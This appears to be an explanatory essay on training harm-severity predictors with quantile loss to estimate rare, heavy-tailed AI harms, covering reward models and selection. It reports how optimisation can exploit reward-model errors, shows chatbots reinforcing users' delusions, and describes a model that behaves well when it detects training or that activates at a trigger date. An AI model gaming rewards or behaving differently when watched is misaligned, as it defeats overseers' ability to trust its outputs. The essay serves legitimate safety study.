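# Training predictors on quantiles of harm: what it does for estimating tail risk in AI outputs

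## Severity, averages and quantiles: the question and its terms

A severity predictor is a model that takes an input to an AI system, alone or with the system's output, and estimates the severity of the outcome, a number that is higher for worse outcomes. Developers usually train such a predictor to give one number per case, the severity to expect on average. They can instead train it to give several quantiles, such as the severity exceeded by one case in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Whether predicting quantiles works better for the rare inputs that lead to very harmful outcomes depends on where the extremes come from and on what "better" means.

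Almost all the text given to such a predictor is harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On the scale for distorting a user's picture of reality, it rated 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,100 conversations, as severe. Severe cases include a chatbot emphatically confirming, over dozens of turns, that a user is the target of organised surveillance. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe ones daily.

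The checks on that predictor show how easily a good overall score can hide errors on severe cases. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a predictor that rated every severe conversation "moderate" would also pass that test. False alarms are another problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that at such rates even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one message in 10,000 shows these signs, a detector that is right 99% of the time, both on messages with the signs and on messages without them, raises about a hundred false alarms for every correct one.

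### Means, quantiles and heavy tails

In an invented set of 10,000 exchanges, 9,990 have severity 0, nine have severity 10 and one has severity 1,000. The mean severity is 0.109, which matches none of the exchanges. The quantile at level τ is the smallest value q such that severity X is at or below q with probability at least τ, written P(X ≤ q) ≥ τ. Here the 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles are both 0, and the 0.9999 quantile is 10. A related measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average severity within a stated worst fraction of cases. For the worst 0.1%, which is ten exchanges, CVaR is 109.

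If the single worst outcome scores 100,000 instead of 1,000, the mean rises to about 10 and the CVaR to about 10,000, but every quantile up to 0.9999 stays the same. One extreme label therefore can't distort a quantile, but a quantile also doesn't measure how bad outcomes get beyond it, whereas CVaR does. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harms of language models, reports CVaR for the worst 5% of prompts, and models with similar average risks had clearly different CVaRs.

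These invented scores assume a scale with meaningful distances between levels, which many safety labels lack. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), for example, treats MIT's severity ratings of nearly 1,500 AI incidents as ordinal, meaning that they rank outcomes without specifying how far apart they are. The mean of ordinal ratings depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. Renumbering the levels without changing their order doesn't change which level a quantile falls on. If "severe" changes from 3 to 300, a 0.999 quantile that fell on "severe" still does.

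A reward model is similar to a severity predictor. It learns from human or machine judgements to score a language model's responses, and developers often use its scores to train that model. Low reward corresponds only loosely to high severity. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to disempower the user.

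A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values become rare so slowly that a few of them can dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1, where a smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, doubling any severity divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2.8. The tail of a normal distribution thins much faster. The chance of exceeding the mean by more than four standard deviations is about three in 100,000, and the chance of exceeding it by more than eight is less than one in a quadrillion.

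Setting x^(−α) equal to 1 − τ gives the Pareto quantile, (1 − τ)^(−1/α). The mean is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Severities above any threshold follow the same distribution, scaled up by the threshold, so CVaR is the quantile multiplied by α/(α − 1).

| Tail exponent α | Mean | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile | CVaR, worst 1% | Share of the mean due to the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
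| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 10 | 7 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22 | 100 | 65 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66 | 534 | 724 | 66% |
| 0.74 | infinite | 504 | 11,300 | infinite | undefined |

In the last row, the mean and the CVaR are not finite, but every quantile still is. This is the simplest argument for training a predictor to estimate quantiles when severity has a heavy tail.

The exponent 0.74 comes from insurance claims of 2020–2024. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) extracted more than 150 multi-victim cyber incidents from these claims and fitted a power law to the number of victims. In the fit, an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The data could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail and a finite mean. The fitted power law has an infinite mean, but the true mean must be finite because the number of possible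 victims is limited. There is less evidence for AI systems. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control them. Part of their evidence is a series of legal cases, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to the wrongful-death suits of 2025 and 2026. This evidence is a reason to take heavy tails seriously, but it does not provide an exponent.

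### Where the tail comes from

Extreme severities can enter at several points between a user's prompt and the harm, and quantile training bears on only some of them.

Some inputs are worse than others, a pattern called a tail across inputs. In the Claude conversations, about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

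A single input can also lead to very different outputs, because a language model samples its response at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of them when it gave one response to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Such rare responses do occur in use. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a million queries a day will produce one a day on average.

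Severity still varies when both input and output are fixed, partly because raters differ. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) models each item as having a true severity that nobody observes, which each rater perceives through their own function and then turns into a score in their own way. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports that for the model Pixtral 12B, more than 20% of the raters' disagreement was at the severe end of the scale. The rest of the variation comes from the consequences, since the same false medical advice does nothing to a reader who ignores it but may kill one who follows it.

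A conditional distribution is the spread of outcomes for a given input, and a conditional quantile is a quantile of that distribution, so it leaves out the tail across inputs. If a predictor reads only the prompt, the distribution covers the randomness of the response, differences between raters and the range of consequences, but if it also reads the response, only raters and consequences still vary. The predictor can learn this variation only if the labels record it. For example, one rating per response, on a scale that stops at "severe", doesn't show whether ten people were hurt or ten thousand.

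Suppose one prompt in a thousand always leads to an outcome of severity 100, and the rest always lead to 0. Severity has an extreme tail across prompts, but the outcome of each prompt is certain, so its mean and all its quantiles are equal, at 100 for the bad prompts and 0 for the others. Quantiles would therefore add nothing to a perfect predictor of the mean. They start to differ from the mean when the predictor can't tell the bad prompts from harmless ones that look similar. It then treats these prompts as a single input with an uncertain outcome, and part of the tail across prompts becomes a tail in the distribution of outcomes for that input. How much quantiles can add thus depends on how well the predictor distinguishes prompts, as well as on how the outcomes themselves vary.

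### Why training on averages leaves rare catastrophes uncontrolled

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a September 2024 essay from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gave the problem much of its present form. Developers train models to do well on average, and an input that comes up once in a billion times adds only a billionth of its loss to that average. A training set of ordinary size will not contain it. The essay's example is an AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions, and that must never suggest one leading to large-scale harm. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that produce catastrophic suggestions and developers train the model until those inputs no longer do. This fails if users later search harder than the red team did, or if the model behaves well because it detects signs that it is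 in training. The group therefore wanted to estimate the probability of catastrophe over a whole distribution of inputs, even when nobody can find an example. At the time, its own methods had not beaten importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events.

The essay raises a difficulty that applies directly to severity predictors. A network feature that tracks lethality might be very informative about the chance of catastrophe but nearly useless for modelling typical inputs. Training on an average loss does little to make the network learn such a feature. The essay calls for a loss more sensitive to the differences that affect catastrophe, and lists how to define it among the approach's major open questions.

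Quantile loss, the training loss that is smallest on average when the prediction is the chosen quantile, is better suited to harm that varies in severity than to a yes-or-no event like the essay's catastrophe. If a prompt leads to catastrophe with probability 0.5%, the 0.99 quantile of the outcome is "no catastrophe", the same as for a prompt with no risk. When there are only two possible outcomes, the probability of catastrophe describes the whole distribution, so a predictor can estimate that probability directly.

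A shift in the inputs can make the worst outcomes much more likely, even if they were rare in training. Wu and Hilton (2024) give this as their motivation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

### What it would mean to generalise to rare harmful inputs

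The hope that a quantile-trained predictor "generalises to rare harmful inputs" bundles together three claims that call for different tests.

The weakest is that the predictor ranks such inputs above ordinary ones. That is enough for some purposes. If a company can have people read only one conversation in a thousand, it needs the right conversations at the top of the list, and their predicted values hardly matter. A good ranking is also possible when the levels of harm are very unclear. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms, four annotators' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but the annotators ordered the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

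The claim about exceedance requires the predicted levels to be correct. An exceedance is a case in which the outcome is worse than the predicted quantile, and for the 0.99 quantile this should happen in 1% of cases among the rare harmful inputs themselves. A correct rate over all inputs does not establish this. If one input in a thousand is harmful, outcomes could exceed the prediction on half of the harmful inputs and 0.95% of the rest, and the overall rate would still be about 1%. Good ranking does not guarantee correct levels either, since halving every prediction preserves the order but makes the exceedance rate wrong. The test also has to select the rare group by its inputs. If cases are selected because their outcomes were severe, even a perfect predictor will seem to fail, because the selection favors exceedances.

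The most ambitious claim is that the predictor forecasts severities beyond the worst label in its training data. Such a forecast depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail, because the training data contain no examples in that range. Henderson and colleagues made their assumption openly when they extended their power law to a cyber event a hundred times larger than the largest in their claims data. They got an average return period of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years across resampled versions of the same data. The claim is meaningless when the labels come from a capped scale, as in the Claude study, because no label can be higher than "severe".

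## How heavy-tailed severity weakens the training signal

When severity is heavy-tailed, its average depends largely on cases that a training set may not contain. If severity follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent α above 1, the worst fraction p of cases contributes a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the mean. This share is p times the CVaR of those cases, p^(−1/α) × α/(α − 1), divided by the overall mean, α/(α − 1).

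The worst one in 10,000 cases supplies about 5% of the mean severity when α = 1.5 and about 43% when α = 1.1. About 90% of random samples of 1,000 cases contain none of these extreme cases. When α = 1.1, the means of those samples average 6.2, far below the true mean of 11. The remaining samples tend to overestimate the mean, because even the mildest of the extreme cases has a severity of about 4,300, which adds 4.3 to the mean of a 1,000-case sample.

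Collecting more labels reduces the error slowly. When the variance is finite, halving the typical error of a sample mean takes four times as many cases. When α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks roughly like n^(−(1 − 1/α)), where n is the number of cases. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many cases at α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many at α = 1.1.

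Squared error, the usual loss for predicting averages, has the same weakness. The loss on one case is (prediction − label)², and its gradient, the slope that determines how far a training step moves the prediction, is twice the error. Suppose α is 1.1 and the predictor gives the correct mean of 11. The median label is 1.9, so the error on it is about 9. One label in 100,000 exceeds 35,000, and a label of that size has a gradient about 3,800 times as large as the median label's and a loss about 15 million times as large. Because a neural network uses the same weights for all inputs, a training step on that label can also change predictions for unrelated prompts. The gradient of the quantile loss has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the label.

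Whether the large gradient does damage depends on why the outcome was so severe, which a single example can't show. If something in the prompt made the severity predictable, the label is the best evidence in the dataset about prompts of that kind, and the developer wants a large step. Once the predictor has learned the pattern, the error and the gradient both shrink. If the outcome was bad luck, say because one reader in a thousand acted on the same false advice, the predictor has no pattern to learn. In a group of 1,000 prompts that the predictor can't tell apart, one label of 35,000 raises the best-fitting prediction for every prompt by 35.

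### What the usual repairs change

Developers have several ways to limit the influence of extreme labels, but most of them change the quantity that the predictor estimates. For Pareto severities, the changes are easy to calculate:

| Treatment of the labels | Quantity estimated | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean | 3 | 11 |
| Clipping at 1,000 | Mean of the clipped severities | 2.9 | 6.0 |
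| Clipping at 100 | Mean of the clipped severities | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Taking logarithms | Geometric mean | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Clipping replaces every label above a limit with the limit. A limit of 1,000 removes 2% of the mean when α is 1.5 but 46% when α is 1.1, and a developer seldom knows α in advance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent trained on clipped profits has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Clipping the gradient instead of the label has a similar effect. A stricter gradient limit moves the prediction closer to the median, which is 1.9 when α is 1.1.

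A predictor trained on the logarithm of severity estimates the average logarithm, which converts back to the geometric mean. This can reverse the ranking of two prompts by average severity. Suppose one prompt always leads to severity 10, while another leads to severity 1 in 99% of cases and 10,000 in the other 1%. The second prompt is about ten times worse on average, but its geometric mean is only 1.1, so the predictor ranks it as much safer. Zero also has no logarithm, so developers have to add a constant to every label to include harmless outcomes. When nearly all labels are zero, the choice of constant matters a great deal.

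The median of means is designed to estimate the true mean. It splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so one extreme label can distort only one group's average. But it can't make up for cases missing from the sample. When α = 1.1, the worst 0.01% of cases supply 43% of the mean. If the sample is split into ten groups of 100, each group has only about a 1% chance of containing any of those cases. The median therefore almost always leaves them out and underestimates the mean, although it does protect against wild overestimates.

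Oversampling increases the number of severe cases in the training data, and its effect depends on how developers select them. Adding prompts on dangerous subjects doesn't change the distribution of outcomes for each prompt, so the correct prediction for each prompt stays the same. Selecting cases by outcome makes severe outcomes too common in the training data, which distorts the predictions. For example, if one in a thousand prompts in a group of similar prompts leads to severity 1,000 and the rest lead to 0, the mean is 1. Repeating each severe case 100 times makes such cases 9% of the training data for that group. The predicted mean rises to about 91 and the 0.99 quantile rises from 0 to 1,000, so training on quantiles doesn't prevent the distortion. Giving each copy a hundredth of the normal weight restores the correct values but removes any benefit of the copying.

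### Capped scales and yes-or-no labels

Many safety labels contain no extreme values because the rating scale removes them before training. Imagine two systems that each produce a harmful output 1% of the time, where "harmful" means a severity of at least 1. Severities above that level follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 3 in the first system and 1.1 in the second. The average harmful output has a severity of 1.5 in the first system and 11 in the second, and the worst 1% of harmful outputs start at 4.6 and 66, respectively. If raters label outputs only as harmful or harmless, both systems yield the same proportion of each label, and no loss function can recover the difference in severity. A scale that ends at "severe" also loses any differences in severity within that top level.

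When severity is labeled on a scale from 0 to 3, no error can exceed 3, so no single label can outweigh thousands of others in the squared error. Training is smooth, but the predictor learns how likely an output is to reach the top level rather than how much harm the output does.

Scores from automatic classifiers also have a ceiling, which can make a tail look heavier than it is. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) collected 30,000 responses from each of four open language models and scored them with Detoxify, a classifier that gives the probability that a text is toxic. A standard fit to the top 5% of scores implied tail exponents between about 0.8 and 1.1. An exponent below 1 means an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. The fit gave these exponents because the classifier assigns almost identical scores, just below the ceiling,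 to a wide range of toxic text. Zhou then converted each probability s to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which have no ceiling. On that scale, a fit to the top 1% of scores described all four models well and showed no heavy tails.

The corrected result still concerns the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, which may have little to do with how much harm the text would cause. "Tail" can also mean something different when scores have a maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a method for choosing among a model's responses, uses rewards between 0 and 1 and estimates a tail exponent from each reward's distance to 1. That exponent describes how densely the highest rewards cluster near 1, so it gives no information about rare outcomes of enormous size.

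### Is harm heavy-tailed?

Everything so far assumes that severity in natural units, such as people hurt or money lost, has a heavy tail. The most direct evidence is the cyber-insurance claims that Henderson and colleagues analysed, which gave a fitted exponent of 0.74, but that estimate comes from little more than 150 incidents. Zhou shows how misleading a sample of that size can be. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 of them above the threshold, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference between the estimates with and without noise shrank to about a thirtieth of what it had been, even though the pilot had passed a goodness-of-fit test.

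Henderson and colleagues couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity is normal. Whether severity is lognormal or Pareto matters much less for training than for forecasts beyond the largest recorded loss, because a sample mean or a squared-error predictor would perform poorly with either. If the natural logarithm of severity has a standard deviation of 2, the worst 0.01% of cases account for about 4% of the mean, close to the 5% for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. The worst 1% account for 37%, compared with 22% for the Pareto.

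For AI incidents, neither MIT's ordinal severity ratings nor the legal cases that Trout and colleagues collected provide a tail exponent, and the exponent probably differs between kinds of harm. A conversation that misleads one user mostly affects that user and a few people around them. An AI agent that corrupts a widely used piece of software could affect everyone who installs it, and harms that spread this way are more likely to have a heavy tail.

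A common objection is that real losses always have a finite true mean and variance, because they are limited by a company's assets and the number of people who exist. Kwa and colleagues accept this for rewards, since a model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many inputs. They still count a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well over their range.

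Limiting severity helps little. If severity follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and every value above a million is counted as exactly a million, the worst 1 in 10,000 cases still account for about 27% of the mean, and a sample of 1,000 is as likely to miss them as before. With α = 0.74, the same limit gives a mean of about 137, while a limit of a billion gives about 840. Only one case in 28,000 exceeds a million, so a few thousand labels would rarely show which limit is closer to the truth. A limit makes the mean finite, but its value depends on an assumption about the worst possible case that can't be checked against the data.

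### Errors in the reward itself

A predictor's errors can also be heavy-tailed, which matters when developers train a language model to score well on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by making the language model more likely to give responses that a reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all responses x, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the new and original models, respectively, give response x. Developers hope that the reward model is reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and that the penalty keeps the language model close to them.

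Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails when the errors are heavy-tailed. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. If U is heavy-tailed under the original model and has a finite mean, a new model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. One can construct such a model by choosing a very high reward t and raising the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses score more than t, so they add at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)). In a heavy-tailed distribution, P(U > t) shrinks so slowly that this bound falls to zero as t grows.

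Suppose rewards follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and an average of 3, so that a response has a one-in-a-billion probability of scoring above a million. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 adds about 300 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.001. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, raising the probability of a score above a million to one in 10,000 would add only 100 to the average, with a KL divergence of about 100.

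When the heavy tail comes from the errors, the extra reward may bring no extra value. The new model can behave like the original almost all the time and occasionally produce a response that gets an enormous score by mistake. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if errors and true values are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true values have no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

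The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training will find them. The same failure can also occur without the penalty, when responses are selected for having rewards above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected responses falls back to that of the original model as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse result for power laws, where the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores if the error has the thicker tail.

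The direction of a severity predictor's errors matters. If the reward is minus the predicted severity, and predictions never fall below zero, the reward can't exceed zero, so training has no extremely high rewards to exploit. However heavy the tail of severity is, it corresponds to very negative rewards, which training moves away from. The remaining danger is that a harmful output gets a predicted severity close to zero, because training would then treat it as one of the best available.

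Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other called Starling-7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama-7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, though one plot of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing extreme. A model that produced the best of them 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

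Later results for ordinary prompts are mostly similar. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tails of rewards closely follow a normal curve across various prompts and models. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. As training with a KL penalty went on, these rewards kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for true quality, rose and then collapsed. The stronger model's score was much steadier when they replaced KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. Part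 of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty overall, since both penalties had the same weight and the Rényi divergences used are never smaller than KL.

The same researchers found a more natural source of heavy tails when they trained a language model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent reward model, with token sequences that didn't have to make sense. Under the KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and quality, as scored by a separate reward model, rose and then fell. So light-tailed scores on a sample of ordinary responses, such as the one from Llama-7B-chat, don't rule out extreme scores on text optimised against the reward model.

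Training against a flawed reward can also go wrong without a heavy tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. They applied six highly ranked reward models to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The difference in averages matters more when N is small, but as N grows, the top score increasingly comes from the group whose scores vary more, even if both groups' scores are normally distributed.

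Wrong answers catch up with correct ones at roughly N = exp(d²/(2s²)) responses, where d is the gap between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. If the gap is 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, N is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, N is about seven. Heavier tails can produce the same failure. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), if wrong answers have the heavier tail, best-of-N selection converges to the worst outcome, even if correct answers usually score higher.

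These findings make the light-tailed measurements less reassuring. The optimistic theorem of Kwa and colleagues requires errors to be independent of true value, and an error that varies more for wrong answers isn't independent. They give a counterexample in which the error is normal and averages zero, but occurs only on responses of middling value. The highest scores then eventually come almost entirely from middling responses. Kwa and colleagues also think this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that optimising against a reward model for too long lowers true quality.

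*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most in this kind of training. "Tail" here means the top-ranked responses, and the paper's theorem assumes that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it involves no heavy-tailed distribution. Training with a KL penalty of weight β ideally multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is its reward. If β is 0.1, the top 10% of responses end up with about 63% of the probability. A reward model that reverses the order of the best responses therefore does little damage when the penalty is strong, but the results collapse as the penalty weakens. A reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the best achievable result, even if it misjudges all the others.

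Their experiments used rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. They refined the rubrics by asking a model what distinguished two strong answers to the same prompt. On health questions, a model trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, with one pair of excellent answers to 26.5%, and with four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both proposed the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which made the experiment cleaner but may have inflated the win rates. Scores on a separate medical benchmark also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. These rubrics stay fixed once reinforcement learning begins, whereas *CARE* (2026) updates its rubrics during training by comparing the current top-scoring response with a reference answer.

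For severity, the result means that different uses of a predictor require accuracy at different ends of its scale. When developers train a language model to minimise predicted severity, the predictor's worst mistake is to rate a harmful output as almost harmless. A predictor used to choose conversations for human review must also separate very severe cases from moderately severe ones, which requires labels that record the difference.

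## What the quantile loss gains and what it gives up

The quantile loss, also known as the pinball or check loss, can penalise errors in one direction more than in the other. When the outcome is above the prediction, the loss is τ times the error. When it is below, the loss is 1 − τ times the error. At τ = 0.99, an outcome 10 above the prediction gives a loss of 9.9 and one 10 below gives a loss of only 0.1, which favours high predictions. At τ = 0.5, both directions count equally, and the best prediction is the median. Statisticians already knew that ordinary sample quantiles minimise a loss of this kind. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended the idea to linear models, where the quantile depends on inputs. A severity predictor can use the same loss with a neural network in place of the linear model.

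Suppose the prediction r rises by a tiny amount d. The loss falls by τd if the outcome is above r and rises by (1 − τ)d otherwise. Let F(r) be the probability that the outcome is at or below r. The expected change in the loss is d × [(1 − τ)F(r) − τ(1 − F(r))], which simplifies to d × [F(r) − τ]. Raising the prediction therefore lowers the expected loss while F(r) is below τ and increases it once F(r) is above τ, so the best prediction is where F(r) = τ, which is the quantile at level τ. At τ = 0.999, that means one outcome above the prediction for every 999 below it. This holds for each input separately, so the best predictor gives the conditional quantile for each input.

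More than one prediction can minimize the expected loss. As Arellano (2009) explains in *Quantile methods*, if F equals τ over a range of values, every prediction in that range has the same expected loss, and choosing the smallest is only a convention. This can easily happen when severities come in a few levels.

### A limit on the pull of extreme labels

The gradient of the quantile loss is −τ when the label is above the prediction and 1 − τ when it is below, however large the error. A label of 35,000 could dominate training under squared error, but under the quantile loss it pulls a prediction of 11 upwards only as hard as a label of 12 does. The derivation also holds when the mean is infinite. The expected loss is then infinite too, but the difference in expected loss between two predictions is finite, and its slope is still F(r) − τ.

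The limit on the gradient is a drawback when the extreme severity was predictable. If the 0.99 quantile for some kind of prompt is 10,000 and the current prediction is 10, the gradient is no larger than if the quantile were 11, so training may need many steps to cover the distance. Predicting the logarithm of severity shortens the distance from 9,990 to about 6.9. This doesn't distort the estimate the way it would for a predictor of the mean, because exponentiating the 0.99 quantile of log severity gives exactly the 0.99 quantile of severity.

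Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen (2020) prove in *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks* that neural networks can learn conditional quantiles under heavy-tailed noise. For quantile functions built from simpler smooth functions, the squared error of the estimated quantile shrinks with the number of labels n at a rate of roughly n^(−2β/(2β + t)), where t is the number of inputs to the hardest of those simpler functions and β measures its smoothness. With β = 2 and t = 4, halving the squared error takes about four times as many labels. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a better rate even when the noise is normal, so heavy tails don't make the rate worse.

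In one of their simulations, the noise had a tail exponent of 2, which makes its variance infinite, and was symmetric, so its mean and median were the same. With 10,000 training cases, a network trained on squared error had a mean squared error of 0.94, and one trained on the quantile loss at τ = 0.5 had 0.01. The squared-error network had already reached 0.98 with 100 cases, so a hundred times more data barely helped it. But the quantile loss didn't always do better on small samples. In another simulation with the same kind of noise, its error with 100 cases was 0.93, against 0.24 for squared error.

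These results support the quantile loss less strongly for severity labels than for noisy measurements. Severity is lopsided, so its median and mean differ, and a median network would accurately estimate the median rather than the mean. The proof also assumes that outcomes have a smooth density, with no single value that occurs often. Yes-or-no labels and labels that are nearly all zero violate this assumption. The density near the quantile must also stay above a positive minimum, and for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 it is about 30,000 times lower at the 0.999 quantile than at the median. The theorem still applies to any fixed quantile level, but its constants can become very large. The simulations didn't test levels above 0.95.

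### Several quantiles in one network

Developers who want several quantiles usually train one network with an output, or head, for each quantile level, and minimise the sum of the heads' losses. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes K evenly spaced levels, k/(K + 1) for k from 1 to K, as the typical choice. With 19 heads the highest level is 0.95, and reaching 0.999 would take 999 heads. A developer interested in the tail therefore has to pick high levels deliberately.

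The heads for high quantiles have little influence on the layers that all heads share. When a head predicts its quantile correctly, a fraction 1 − τ of labels fall above the prediction and give a gradient of size τ, while a fraction τ fall below it and give one of size 1 − τ. The average size is therefore 2τ(1 − τ), which is 0.5 for the median head and about 0.002 for the 0.999 head. As a result, the shared layers mostly learn features that help with ordinary severities. The Alignment Research Center raised a version of this problem about features for catastrophe. Multiplying the 0.999 head's loss by 250 would even out the averages, but each rare label above the prediction would then give a gradient of about 250, which would make training much noisier.

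Separate heads can also produce quantile curves that cross, which true quantiles never do. For the same prompt, the 0.99 head might predict 40 and the 0.999 head 35. Shen and colleagues show a simulated dataset on which unconstrained curves for nine levels cross repeatedly. The simplest repair is to sort the predictions after training, so that 35 becomes the 0.99 quantile and 40 the 0.999 quantile. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) studies this method, called rearrangement.

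Other repairs build the order of the quantiles into the network. Madrid Padilla and colleagues predict the lowest quantile and then add a gap for each higher level, using the function log(1 + e^h), which is positive for any network output h. Shen and colleagues predict the average of all the quantiles and the positive gaps between them. They advise against using the common ReLU function for the gaps because it can produce exact zeros. A gap of zero may be correct for mostly harmless prompts, since several quantiles can all be 0, but the function Shen and colleagues use can come as close to zero as necessary.

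A network can also take τ itself as an input, so that one output covers every level. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) forces that output to rise with τ, while *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022) adds a penalty that discourages crossing but doesn't rule it out. All these methods make the predictions more consistent, and sharing information between levels may make them more accurate, but none of them adds labels in the tail. If the true 0.999 quantile is 500, a prediction of 35 is still badly wrong, even if a repair has placed it just above the predicted 0.99 quantile.

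### Few labels above a high quantile

At τ = 0.999, about ten of 10,000 labels fall above the target quantile, and chance makes that number vary from about four to 17. Arellano shows that the standard error of a sample quantile is approximately √(τ(1 − τ)/n) divided by the density at the quantile. For Pareto severities with α = 1.5 and 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.7% of the median and 21% of the 0.999 quantile. With α = 1.1, it is about 29% of the 0.999 quantile.

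Those figures apply to one quantile for the whole dataset, but a severity predictor has to estimate a separate quantile for each kind of prompt. If the 10,000 labels are split equally among 100 unrelated kinds, each kind has 100 labels, and only about one kind in ten has any label above its own 0.999 quantile. For the others, even the worst label is below the quantile being estimated. The predictor can do better only by applying what it learns from one kind of prompt to another, and whether it does so correctly has to be tested.

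Scarcity also makes training uneven. When the 0.999 prediction is correct, about 90% of random batches of 100 cases contain no label above it, and these batches push the prediction down slightly. The rest push it up by a much larger amount. The gradient from one label can't exceed 1, but it is still 999 times as large for a label just above the prediction as for one just below it.
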